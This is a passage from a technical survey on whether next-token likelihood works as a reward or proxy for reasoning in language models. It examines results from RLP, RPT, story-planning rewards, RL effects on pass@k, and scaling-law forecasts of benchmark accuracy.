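5. The reward for a thought is the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second, so it is positive if the prediction after the thought is better than the copy's.
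6. RL makes thoughts with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. The gradient passes only through the tokens of the thoughts, so no update directly trains the model to predict the true token.

Suppose the true token has a probability of 0.5 after one thought and 0.1 after another, and the lagged copy gives it 0.2. The rewards are ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.92 and ln(0.1/0.2) = −0.69, which lie 0.80 above and below their average of 0.11. If the lagged copy had given the token 0.05 instead, the rewards would be 2.30 and 0.69, still 0.80 above and below their average.

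The lagged copy therefore cancels out of the update, because it makes the same prediction for every thought at a given position and the update depends only on how each thought compares with the others. By the published formulas, the copy is used to measure whether thinking helped but does not affect what the model learns. *RLP* presents the copy as a safeguard against gaming the reward and compares four speeds at which it can follow the model. Benchmark averages for the four speeds ranged from 38.8% to 39.5%. If the software follows the formulas, these differences are due to chance, and other differences of less than a point in the same experiments are weak evidence.

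The remaining reward is the log-probability of the true token after a single thought, which by Jensen's inequality is a lower bound on the marginal log-likelihood. RLP thus resembles the version of JEPO that doesn't train directly on the reference answer, and that version did worse on proofs. But RLP has the advantage of predicting only one token after each thought, so the thought influences the scored text far more than it would influence a 300-token proof.

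### Perplexity and benchmark scores after RLP

*RLP* reports perplexities for Qwen3-1.7B-Base before and after training. WikiText-103 is a collection of Wikipedia articles, and Nemotron-CrossThink is a dataset of reasoning questions and answers.

| | WikiText-103 perplexity | WikiText-103 NLL | CrossThink perplexity | CrossThink NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLP | 5.83 | 1.77 | 2.91 | 1.06 |
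| After RLP | 4.48 | 1.50 | 2.36 | 0.86 |

These improvements are large, but the paper never specifies whether the model wrote thoughts before its predictions, so it is unclear which likelihood they measure. The paper introduces the figures as perplexity on ordinary tokens, which suggests plain-text NLL, but then explains them with a theorem about prediction after a thought and credits the thoughts with the improvement. If the model wrote thoughts, the figures show that the training achieved its aim but don't measure plain-text NLL. If it didn't, the improvements are much more surprising, because the updates trained only the thoughts and any benefit to direct prediction would have had to come through the shared parameters.

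The results also don't include the perplexity of a copy of the model that received ordinary training on the same text. That copy would probably have improved too, so the figures cannot show how much of the gain comes from reasoning.

The evidence on problem-solving is better because the experiments include both further training and controls. The next table shows average accuracy on mathematics and science benchmarks. Both versions of each model received the same further training, which was SFT on reasoning traces followed by RL on mathematics problems.

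| | Qwen3-1.7B | Nemotron-Nano-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30.3% | 42.8% |
| After RLP | 36.0% | 61.3% |
| Base model after SFT and RL | 39.3% | 65.3% |
| RLP model after SFT and RL | 42.5% | 68.1% |

For Nemotron, the advantage shrinks from 18.5 points to 2.8 after the later training. Part of the initial gain probably came from learning to finish a response and give a readable answer, which the later training also teaches. An earlier Nemotron checkpoint scored 11.6% on MMLU, a test with four options per question, where random guessing would give 25%, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. The remaining advantage of about three points for both models is more convincing evidence of better reasoning.

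RLP helped on most tests, but the averages hide some losses. RLP lowered Nemotron's score from 70.6% to 57.2% on AMC23, a set of contest problems, and from 80.0% to 78.7% on MATH500. Qwen's score on GPQA fell from 27.5% to 27.0% when averaged over four sampled runs, although its greedy score improved. After SFT and RL, the Nemotron model without RLP still had the higher average of sampled science scores, 66.9% to 64.8%.

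RLP also uses more computation than ordinary training on the same documents. To allow for this, one experiment trained RLP on 170 million tokens of CrossThink text and a control on 6 billion, a budget that counted each token in RLP's thoughts as a training token. This favoured the control, because generating a token takes about a third as much computation as training on one. The averages below are higher than those in the previous table because they leave out AIME 2025.

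| Qwen3-1.7B | Tokens of text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0 | 34.2% |
| Next-token training, same text | 170 million | 35.0% |
| Next-token training, matched computation | 6 billion | 38.0% |
| RLP | 170 million | 43.4% |

The 6-billion-token control is much fairer than the smaller one, which made only about 28 updates at the stated batch size, compared with 200 for RLP. Both controls used a learning rate of at most one millionth, which is low for next-token training, so a better-tuned control might narrow the gap. But the size of RLP's lead, more than five points, suggests that extra computation doesn't fully explain it.

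RLP did not need text with worked solutions, and it reached an average of 42.1% with 170 million tokens of general web pages. The length of the thoughts mattered far more than the type of text. The overall score was 42.2% with a limit of 2,048 tokens but 11.5% with a limit of 64, well below the model's 34.0% before RLP. With the shorter limit, the model probably learned to stop reasoning too soon to solve the benchmark problems. A reward for better prediction can therefore make a model much worse at other tasks if it encourages habits that don't suit them.

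*RLP* also compares its reward directly with RPT's exact-match reward. With matched computation, RLP averaged 46.0% on mathematics benchmarks and RPT averaged 36.7%, while the untrained model scored 36.0%. This supports rewarding changes in probability, at least for a small base model that seldom predicts a difficult token correctly. RPT had worked better when it started from a larger model that could already reason.

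### Rewarding the meaning of the next sentence

Likelihood and exact matching both depend on the writer's precise words. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) removed this dependence by asking the model to predict a whole sentence and using a second language model to compare the prediction with the true text. The reward is 1 if the meaning is the same. The model is given only the preceding text in one of the two tasks, while in the other it fills in a missing sentence and is also given the sentence after it.

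The judge was too strict at first, because the model sometimes predicted the content of two or three sentences at once. Li and colleagues therefore gave the judge the next several sentences and asked whether the prediction matched the beginning of that passage.

Before RL, a short round of SFT taught the models to follow instructions. The fair comparison is with the SFT models, since the base models often failed to answer in a usable form.

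| Qwen3-4B | After SFT | After RL on text |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 77.8% | 80.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | 59.7% | 64.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 31.3% | 39.4% |
| AIME 2024, pass@1 | 20.6% | 27.2% |
| AIME 2025, pass@1 | 21.9% | 27.2% |

Gains were smaller for Qwen3-8B, and a three-billion-parameter Llama did not improve on MMLU. Li and colleagues also gave Qwen3-4B ordinary binary-reward RL on mathematics after the text-based training. It then scored 2.3 points higher on AIME 2024 and 1.3 points higher on AIME 2025 than a model that had only the binary-reward RL. The corpus also contained selected mathematics questions and answers, so web text alone may not account for the improvement in mathematics.

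These results matter for using likelihood as a proxy because the reward does not depend on likelihood. A model can earn the full reward for a paraphrase even if it assigns the original wording a very low probability. Training on text can therefore improve reasoning without directly rewarding the likelihood of that text.

### Stories and other open-ended writing

Likelihood is especially attractive as a reward for stories, because accuracy is undefined for them. It has to be compared with the judgements of readers or other models instead.

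Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, trained Qwen 2.5 models to plan the next chapter of a novel. The model receives a sketch of the whole story, a summary of what has happened so far, descriptions of the main characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. It then reasons and writes a detailed plan, which a frozen copy of the starting model uses to write the chapter.

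The same frozen copy provides the reward. It computes the perplexity of the real next chapter with and without the plan, and the improvement is

I = 100 × (1 − perplexity with plan / perplexity without plan)

The reward is 0 if I is below 0.05%, 0.5 if it is between 0.05% and 1%, 0.9 if it is between 1% and 2%, and 1 if it is 2% or more. Even a 2% improvement makes the full text of a 3,000-token chapter about 10²⁶ times as likely.

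This design is cleaner than most. The frozen copy never learns, so only the plan's contents can improve its predictions, not growing familiarity with the style of the books. An empty plan also earns no reward, which may explain why the model kept writing plans, whereas the traces for proofs almost disappeared. Here too, untrained plans made perplexity slightly worse, by 0.06% on average with the seven-billion-parameter model.

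Gurung and Lapata used 30 books published in or after 2024, so that the models were unlikely to have seen them. They trained on 1,004 chapters from 22 books and kept 162 chapters from four books for validation and 181 from another four for testing. Human judges compared chapters in pairs and, on almost all measures, preferred chapters based on the trained model's plans to those from untrained models and SFT models.

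This is the best evidence that a likelihood reward can improve writing, because the judges were people whose opinions were never part of the reward. It supports the assumption that a plan which makes the real chapter more predictable also leads to a better new one. But the test chapters come from only four books, so the stronger preference for science fiction and fantasy could reflect individual novels rather than genres. The preference for the trained model also doesn't show that its chapters with the largest likelihood gains were its best. A plan might make a chapter more predictable just by naming the people and places that appear in it.

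*OPERA* relies on judgements by other models. For open-ended writing, the model writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the software ranks them by how likely each one makes the reference response. This rank determines 30% of the reward. The other 70% depends on how many times the model makes the reference more likely by reconsidering its reasoning, with words such as "wait" or "but".

The experimenters checked the ranking against GPT-4o's on 50 writing prompts. The average rank correlation was 0.58 by Spearman's measure and 0.54 by Kendall's. If there were no ties, a Kendall correlation of 0.54 would mean that the two rankings put about 77% of pairs in the same order, well above the 50% expected by chance. But the comparison shows agreement with one model, which has its own stylistic biases, not with human readers.

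The tests of Qwen3-8B make it possible to separate the parts of the reward. Language models graded all four writing benchmarks.

| Training | HelloBench completion | HelloBench generation | Creative Writing V3 | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 38.7 | 42.0 | 71.9 | 76.6 |
| SFT, then likelihood rank | 38.9 | 41.6 | 71.3 | 77.2 |
| SFT, then reconsideration reward | 33.7 | 46.6 | 68.6 | 77.0 |
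| SFT, then both | 38.9 | 49.8 | 72.9 | 78.2 |
| SFT, then a rubric scored by a judge model | 32.5 | 45.1 | 71.5 | 76.4 |

Ranking responses by likelihood alone added almost nothing to SFT. The combined reward did better, but only its gain on WritingBench is clearly larger than the published standard deviation, which is about 0.6 on that benchmark, 7 points on HelloBench completion, 10 on HelloBench generation and 2 on Creative Writing V3. The combined reward did at least as well as the rubric, which is useful if a judge model is expensive or unreliable, but the evidence that higher likelihood produced better writing is weak.

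*OPERA* also tests the reasoning directly in a simpler experiment, where Qwen3-8B writes the final response after being given a trace from a stronger model. Its score on a creative writing test rose from 25.7 to between 26.3 and 31.8, depending on which model wrote the trace. Better reasoning can therefore improve a story, although this experiment doesn't involve likelihood.

### Does better prediction cause better problem-solving?

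Training that rewards useful thoughts also gives a model practice at writing reasoning traces, staying on the subject and finishing with a readable answer. This practice could improve benchmark scores even if better prediction did not. When likelihood and accuracy both rise during such training, one may have caused the other, or the practice may have caused both.

Tian and colleagues provide a partial test. They measured next-token accuracy, then gave five models the same RL on mathematics and evaluated them on 600 problems.

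| Model | Next-token accuracy | Problems solved before RL | Problems solved after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 31.1% | 23.0% | 51.0% |
| Same model after RPT | 35.9% | 23.2% | 48.5% |
| Same model after Tian and colleagues' method | 46.9% | 24.1% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 35.8% | 12.8% | 54.2% |
| Same model after Tian and colleagues' method | 59.1% | 25.2% | 64.3% |

Next-token accuracy and problem solving after RL are only loosely related. RPT made the first model better at predicting tokens but slightly worse at solving problems after RL. In Dong and colleagues' own experiment, the RPT model solved more problems after RL, 58.3% compared with 52.7%. They used 200 test problems, and with samples of this size chance alone could produce either difference. Tian and colleagues' own method raised the first model's next-token accuracy by almost 16 points, but raised the share of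 problems it solved after RL by less than 4 points.

The ten-point gain for Qwen3-14B is too large to attribute to chance, but shorter reasoning, rather than better prediction, could plausibly explain it. This stage limited responses to 4,096 tokens, and Tian and colleagues' method trains models to reason briefly. A model that usually wrote long traces would often have reached that limit before finishing, which could explain Qwen3-14B's very low starting score of 12.8%.

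A stronger test would train two copies of the model on the same text with the same number and length of thoughts. One copy would receive the real likelihood rewards. The other would have its rewards shuffled among the thoughts at each position, giving it the same practice but no information about which thoughts improved prediction. If only the first copy became better at solving problems, practice alone could not explain the gain.

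## Likelihood of solutions before and after training

Researchers measure how training changes the likelihood of complete solutions by sampling solutions from a model before and after training and scoring them all with both versions. Most of this work concerns binary-reward RL. It helps explain why RL can make a model more accurate on a single attempt but less likely to succeed at least once in several hundred attempts.

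### Scoring solutions in both directions

When the base model scores the trained model's solutions, high perplexity means training led to text the base model would rarely write. When the trained model scores the base model's solutions, high perplexity means the trained model would rarely write them.

Yue and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B to compute the perplexity of responses to two AIME 2024 problems. For each problem, they took 16 responses from this base model and 16 from a copy trained with binary-reward RL. The perplexities of the RL responses fell in the lower part of the range for the base model's own responses. They conclude that RL introduced no new reasoning paths.

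Two problems are too few to support that conclusion. Per-token perplexity is also a weak test of it, because the average can hide one decisive step that the base model would almost never take, as in the copying example.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) provides evidence that a small share of tokens accounts for most of the gain from RL. It combines Qwen3-4B-Base with a copy trained by GRPO, using the RL copy's most probable token at the roughly 4% of positions where the two models' top choices differ and sampling from the base model everywhere else. This recovers 90.5% of the gain from RL, so perplexity over a whole solution mostly reflects tokens that contribute little to the gain.

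Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, carried out a larger study in both directions. They trained two Qwen2.5-Math models and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on about 40,000 DeepScaleR problems, without a penalty for leaving the base model. They measured perplexity at successive checkpoints, using 16 responses per problem on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, MATH500 and Minerva, and found three trends:

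- The RL model's responses became more likely under the base model.
- The base model's original responses became less likely under the RL model. The correct ones had even higher perplexity than the full set.
- Where RL raised accuracy on a problem, the base model had already given correct solutions a fairly high likelihood. Where RL lowered accuracy, their initial likelihood was lower.

A lower sampling temperature could produce the first trend, because it also favours responses that are likely under the base model. Yue and colleagues raised an RL model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's. The RL model's success over many attempts improved slightly but still fell short of the base model's, so RL does more than lower the temperature.

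Part of the second trend must occur because NLL is a proper scoring rule, so any change to the base model's probabilities makes its old responses less likely on average. The result for correct responses is more informative because RL rewards correctness.

The third trend depends on how Nguyen and colleagues selected problems. On MATH500 and Minerva, they compared the 64 problems that improved most with the 64 that worsened most, but on the AIME tests they used only three of each. If the accuracy on each problem also came from 16 responses, its standard error could be as high as 12.5 percentage points, so chance probably put some problems in the wrong group.

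### Why correct solutions can become less likely

Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that a binary reward gives the same score to a model that always repeats one correct solution and a model that uses many correct ones. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| | Correct solution A | Correct solution B | Wrong responses | Average NLL of the base model's correct solutions |
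|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.37 |
| Filtered model | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Concentrated model | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 1.85 |

The filtered model is the base model with its wrong responses removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up. It has the smallest KL divergence from the base model of any distribution that is always correct. If RL produced the filtered model, every correct base solution would become more likely. Nguyen and colleagues measured higher perplexities, which are closer to what the concentrated model would produce.

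Some of the change in likelihood may reflect only wording. On AIME problems, the RL-trained model in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* consistently began with "Alright, I have this problem" and averaged 3.2 distinct openings per 16 responses, compared with 15.6 for the base model. A model that favors one opening assigns lower likelihood to most of the base model's solutions, even if it still uses their methods.

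In theory, a penalty for diverging from the base model preserves variety. With a penalty of weight β, ideal training multiplies the base probability of every correct response by e^(1/β), then rescales all probabilities to sum to 1. In the example, β = 0.2 would give a success rate of 99.3%, and solution A would remain 1.5 times as likely as B. As β approaches zero, the result approaches the filtered model.

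Dymetman argues that this no longer holds when a network cannot represent the ideal distribution exactly. With a small β, the training objective favours a slight gain in accuracy even when it comes with a large loss of variety. At β = 0.001, a gain of only 0.05 percentage points in success rate offsets the filtered model's advantage over the concentrated one. Yue and colleagues found that adding a penalty with this weight left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower.

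The solutions that are likely after RL training tend to be those that were likely before it. The model samples a correct solution more often when that solution is more probable, so RL reinforces it more often. Nguyen and colleagues show this in a small simulation with 50 possible actions, two of them correct. After ten updates, maximum-likelihood training made the two correct actions equally probable, while RL favoured the one that was more probable at first.

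*Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (Deng, Chen et al., 2025) also found that, in real training runs with Qwen2.5-7B, token probabilities changed most in low-perplexity responses. Giving these responses more weight improved AIME accuracy more than favouring high-perplexity ones. About 3% of responses then had faults such as repetition or mixed languages, compared with about 7% when high-perplexity responses were favoured. Reinforcing likely responses can therefore be useful, even if it reduces variety.

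Training on one problem also affects solutions to others, because all of them depend on the same parameters. For a small update on a response y to problem x, the change in the log-likelihood of a solution y′ to another problem x′ is approximately

Δ log π(y′|x′) ≈ η · A · ∇log π(y|x) · ∇log π(y′|x′)

Here η is the learning rate and A is positive if the response earned an above-average reward. If the two gradients point in opposing directions, reinforcing y makes y′ less likely. When y′ is correct, Nguyen and colleagues call this negative interference. They tracked four base-model responses to each training problem and found that the effect grew during training.

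Changes in the log-likelihood of correct solutions between pairs of checkpoints also correlated strongly with changes in pass@128. This connects solution likelihood directly to success over many attempts. But both quantities tend to fall as training continues, so checkpoints further apart will usually show larger falls in both, even if neither causes the other.

The Qwen2.5-Math models, for example, solve some problems by writing Python code and others in ordinary language. Ordinary language initially worked better on the training problems, but code worked better on Minerva. During RL, the model gradually stopped using code and got worse at the Minerva problems it had solved that way.

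### One attempt and several hundred

In Nguyen and colleagues' study, single-attempt accuracy rose for all three models on all four tests, but the success rate over the largest number of attempts fell in ten of the twelve cases. One of the two exceptions was on Minerva. The Minerva results also include a method called SELF, which trains only on problems that the model's greedy response gets wrong. SELF adds ordinary likelihood training on the base model's responses to keep them probable.

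| Model | Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | None | 16.8% | 70.7% |
| | GRPO | 24.0% | 65.1% |
| | SELF | 23.1% | 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | None | 11.6% | 66.9% |
| | GRPO | 29.4% | 60.7% |
| | SELF | 30.4% | 71.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | None | 8.3% | 49.3% |
| | GRPO | 15.8% | 50.7% |
| | SELF | 17.0% | 57.4% |

The series behind MaxRL turns pass@k into evidence about likelihood. Averaged over problems, it becomes

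average NLL = (1 − pass@1) + (1 − pass@2)/2 + (1 − pass@3)/3 + …

This is the marginal NLL of giving a correct answer by any route. Pass@1 has the largest weight, but the many terms with large k add up. A model that improves at k = 1 but gets worse at k = 256 can have a better or worse marginal NLL, depending on where the curves cross and what happens beyond 256 attempts. The Minerva results for the two Qwen models do not show which happened.

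The evidence is clearer late in training. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs (passes through the data) on the MATH training set, with eight attempts per problem. After epoch 5, the success rate on the training problems rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, but accuracy on MATH500 stayed at about 72%. Averaged over Minerva and OlympiadBench (another set of hard problems), pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between epochs 5 and 20, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The marginal NLL on these problems probably rose, since there was almost no gain at k = 1 to offset the losses at large k.

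Chen, Zheng and colleagues attribute the fall to pass@256 levelling off. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated success rate is 1/8, and at that rate the chance of 256 failures in a row is about 10⁻¹⁵. More training on that problem can't noticeably raise pass@256, but it still changes parameters that the model also uses for other problems. The share of problems that the model solved in seven or eight of eight attempts grew from 16.0% to 64.3% during training, so most later updates came from problems where pass@256 had little room to rise.

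This calculation is slightly exaggerated, because one success in eight attempts can be luck. A model with a 1% success rate has an 8% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts, and its pass@256 is 92%, which leaves some room for improvement.

### Whether RL makes new problems solvable

Yue and colleagues interpret the fall in pass@k as evidence that RL does not create new reasoning abilities. On AIME 2024, their base model could solve nearly all the problems that the RL model could. Chen, Zheng and colleagues reply that a falling average can hide real gains. They found that some problems their base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, although more problems went from solvable to unsolvable.

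Chance could explain part of this movement in both directions. A model with a success rate of 0.001 on a problem has a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts, so repeating the test would make some problems look newly solvable even without training.

In a second, more convincing experiment, Chen, Zheng and colleagues updated the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. The more successes the training problems had, the more pass@256 fell. Wrong answers earned a reward of −1, so training could presumably make failed responses less likely and shift probability to untried ones.

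The results for SELF agree with this. At the largest number of attempts, SELF did better than the base model in nine of twelve comparisons. SELF changed both the choice of problems and the penalty, so these comparisons do not show which change helped. But the narrowing in ordinary GRPO runs seems to depend on the training recipe and is not an unavoidable effect of binary rewards.

### Overconfidence from long fine-tuning

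SFT can also make a model more likely to solve a problem in one attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts. *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (Chen, Raventós et al., 2025) fine-tuned the Llama-3-8B base model on the answers to 12,000 MATH problems, without reasoning traces, and tested it on 500 others.

| Epochs of training | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 | Pass@4,000 (approx.) |
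|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

By the fourth epoch, the model gave much higher probability to its greedy answers, but only a small share of the most confident ones were correct. When a model gives high probability to a wrong answer, repeated sampling mostly produces that same answer. Interpolating between the published values in the pass@k series gives an average NLL of about 5 after one epoch and 6 after four, counting only the terms up to about k = 4,000. The held-out likelihood of a correct answer therefore seems to have fallen while sampled accuracy improved, even though the training loss was an NLL.

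The effect was much milder when the model learned from worked solutions. Pass@1 rose from 4.3% after one epoch to 9.0% after three and 9.9% after five. Pass@64 rose from 51.2% to 61.7%, then fell to 60.9%, a drop close to the statistical error. Confidence in the most common answer also rose less than in direct-answer training.

To limit overconfidence, Chen, Raventós and colleagues replace the usual loss, −log p, with −log(1 − (1 − p)^N), where N is the number of attempts the model will get. The new loss multiplies the usual gradient by a factor that shrinks as the model becomes more confident. With N = 256, the factor is 0.88 at p = 0.001, 0.21 at p = 0.01 and almost zero at p = 0.05. In the runs with worked solutions, an approximate version with N = 64 raised pass@64 after five epochs from 60.9% to 64.3% but lowered pass@1 from 9.9% to 7.8%.

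The effect of training also depends on where the solutions come from. Yue and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained with SFT on reasoning traces from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k they tested. SFT can therefore widen the range of problems a model solves when the traces contain methods that are new to it.

### Ordinary text before and after training

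Post-training can make a model much worse at predicting ordinary text. *An Empirical Study of Qwen3 Quantization* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied how storing models at lower precision affects them. Its full-precision baselines on WikiText2, a dataset of Wikipedia articles, also allow a comparison of the Qwen3 base models with the post-trained versions, which can reason before answering.

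| Model size, in parameters | WikiText2 perplexity, base → finished | C4 perplexity, base → finished | MMLU accuracy, base → finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 12.7 → 20.9 | 17.1 → 25.4 | 52.3% → 47.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 9.39 → 16.7 | 13.4 → 19.2 | 61.0% → 60.0% |
| 4 billion | 7.90 → 13.7 | 11.6 → 16.6 | 73.0% → 69.7% |

Post-training raised NLL by 0.50 to 0.58 per token on WikiText2 and by 0.36 to 0.40 on C4. The post-trained four-billion-parameter model predicts Wikipedia text slightly worse than the 0.6-billion-parameter base model but scores 17 points higher on MMLU, so plain-text perplexity would rank the two in the wrong order. Because post-training also teaches a model to follow instructions and hold conversations, these figures do not show how much of the increase came from learning to reason. The lower Wikipedia NLL in *RLP* does not contradict these results, since that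 training rewarded better prediction of text.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) isolates RL but uses deliberately incorrect rewards. It measures the perplexity of fixed benchmark text at the start of training and after 50, 100 and 150 steps. For Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, both answer perplexity and full-text perplexity rose. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, full-text perplexity also rose, but answer perplexity fell. The paper attributes the fall to memorized answers, because the Qwen model could complete MATH500 problems from partial prompts before RL and the Llama and OLMo models could not. On LiveMathBench, which the paper uses as an uncontaminated comparison, Qwen's perplexity stayed high.

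The experiment shows that RL can make recorded answers more likely without teaching the model to solve the problems. A fall in answer NLL is therefore poor evidence of better reasoning when the model may have seen the test during pretraining. Training with correct rewards may affect ordinary text differently.

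## Studies of pretraining loss and later task accuracy

Developers have to choose a base model's data, size and training budget before they can test how well it reasons. Loss helps with these choices because it improves measurably even in models too small to solve reasoning problems. It works best for predicting how a larger model trained with the same recipe will perform, and is much less reliable for comparing models that differ in data or training method.

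### Forecasting accuracy in two steps

A two-step forecast predicts a larger model's accuracy from a series of small models. The researcher fits one curve that relates training compute to a loss, and another that relates the loss to accuracy. The researcher then extends the first curve to the larger model's planned compute and uses the second to convert the predicted loss to accuracy. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) in training, roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For example, training a model with 7 billion parameters on 140 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs.

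The developers of Llama 3 used this method for multiple-choice tests. They took the NLL of the correct option as the intermediate loss and related it to accuracy with an S-shaped curve. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on models of up to 17 billion parameters. All the models in its main experiments had the same design and were trained on the same mixture of web text, code and mathematical reasoning. The log-probability of the correct answer, the evaluation loss and the Brier score (the squared error of the model's probabilities) all fitted accuracy closely, with an R² above 0.95.

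Such a close fit is easy to obtain within one recipe. Extra compute lowers loss and raises accuracy, so almost any quantity that improves steadily with compute will track accuracy. Three different proxies worked about equally well, which supports this explanation. The fit justifies using loss to forecast a larger model's accuracy within the same recipe, but gives little reason to trust loss when comparing recipes.

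Depending on the data mixture, pretraining loss may not predict accuracy on a task at all. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models only on the web pages in C4, accuracy on general questions still rose predictably with compute, but accuracy on mathematics and code stayed at chance. A falling loss on web text would therefore not have indicated progress on mathematics or code.

### Forecasting accuracy directly from compute

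Krajewski and colleagues propose leaving out the loss and predicting accuracy from compute alone:

−ln Q = A / C^α

Here C is training compute, and A and α are positive numbers fitted separately for each benchmark. Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. If Q is 55% and α is 0.3, ten times as much compute would halve −ln Q from 0.60 to 0.30 and raise Q to 74%.

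The left-hand side resembles an NLL, but it averages over problems before taking the logarithm, so a few problems that the model almost never solves cannot dominate it the way they can dominate the average NLL.

The researchers compared the methods by fitting each one to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs and using it to predict the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The relative error is the absolute error divided by the true accuracy.

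| Forecast | Average relative error | Average error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, with the formula above | 2.0% | 1.5 |
| Direct, with a curve that can change slope once | 2.7% | 2.0 |
| Two-step, with a straight line from NLL to accuracy | 6.7% | 4.4 |
| Two-step, with an S-shaped curve from NLL to accuracy | 6.4% | 4.7 |

Krajewski and colleagues attribute the larger two-step errors to compounding, because the curve from NLL to accuracy can amplify a small error in the predicted NLL. In an invented example, accuracy is 1 / (1 + e^(5(L − 1))), where L is the NLL. Near L = 1, an error of 0.05 in the NLL changes the predicted accuracy by about 6 percentage points. Near L = 0.4, where accuracy is 95%, the same error changes the prediction by about 1 point.

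The direct method is convincingly better for this recipe, but the table probably overstates the accuracy of both methods on reasoning tasks. The paper describes the table's figures as averages over all benchmarks, but elsewhere it reports an average relative error of 4.7% for the direct formula on all twelve. That average includes errors of 9.7% on GSM8K and 13.4% on LBPP, a set of programming problems. The comparison with the two-step method therefore seems to leave out some of the harder tests.

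The direct method also needs models that can already do the task to some extent. The researchers fitted the formula only to runs that scored at least five percentage points above chance. A developer whose small models all score near zero would have no runs to fit, and a likelihood measure could help in that case. Both methods were tested on base models, so the results do not show whether a forecast would still hold after instruction tuning or RL.

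The same study extends the direct approach to repeated sampling. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the failure measure −ln(pass@k) fell roughly as a power of k, and it fell faster for models with more training compute. A formula that included this interaction had an average relative error of 7.9% on larger compute budgets and values of k than those used to fit it. Extra training can therefore make extra attempts more useful, at least on this test, unlike in the late stages of the RL and SFT runs in which pass@256 fell.

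### Equal losses and different results

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) found downstream scaling much less orderly. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, they reanalysed existing scaling data and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely. The accurate forecasts above are compatible with this finding because they come from twelve popular benchmarks and a fixed recipe, and exclude the noisiest results near chance. A new task may not scale as smoothly as those benchmarks.

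Choosing among models of the same size is a harder test of loss than forecasting the effect of scale. Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, trained 50 variants of a one-billion-parameter model, varying features such as the pretraining objective and data. For pairs of variants, they tested whether the one with lower perplexity would do better on tasks after SFT. Predictions based on perplexity were wrong more than 60% of the time, which is worse than chance.

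Holding size constant removes the main reason loss and accuracy usually improve together. Changes to the objective can also affect perplexity without making a model easier to fine-tune. The result is strong evidence against using pretraining perplexity to choose among such variants. It does not imply that worse perplexity is generally better, because the error rate depends on the variants compared.

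In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) show that models can differ in later task accuracy even when they all reach the lowest possible loss. They trained models to fill in missing words in text they had generated from random grammars, a simple statistical process with hidden states, and an existing language model. Because they had generated the text, they knew the true probability of every missing word and could calculate the lowest achievable loss.

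Once their models were close to this minimum, Liu and colleagues found three ways to change later performance while keeping the loss almost the same:

- Training for longer improved performance on later tasks, even after the loss had stopped falling.
- Larger models did better than smaller ones with almost the same loss.
- Adding an objective designed to harm performance on later tasks made models worse without raising the pretraining loss.

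The better models had flatter minima, which means that small changes to their parameters raised the loss less. Liu and colleagues also proved that ordinary training with small random batches favours flatter minima in this setting.

These differences appeared when the researchers trained a classifier on the model's internal representations or fine-tuned the whole model. Two models that assign identical probabilities to every text would have the same sampled accuracy, because they would write the same responses with the same frequency. They could still respond differently to more training, because the same predictions can come from different internal representations. The study is therefore more relevant to predicting the results of SFT or RL than to predicting a base model's current accuracy. It shows only that such differences are possible, since models trained on real text do not get this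 close to the minimum loss.

### Scoring a stronger model's reasoning

A model's loss on a good solution may be a better guide to its reasoning than its average loss on ordinary text. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (Koh, Suk and colleagues, 2025) introduced rBridge, a weighted form of expert-trace NLL, to predict the reasoning performance of large models from models with one billion parameters or fewer. The accuracy of such small models is often too noisy to be useful. On MATH500, for example, the one-billion-parameter model's accuracy tended to fall during pretraining, while the accuracy of larger models rose.

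The method works as follows:

1. A frontier model (one of the strongest available) solves each benchmark problem and writes out its reasoning. The researcher keeps the reasoning and drops the separate final answer.
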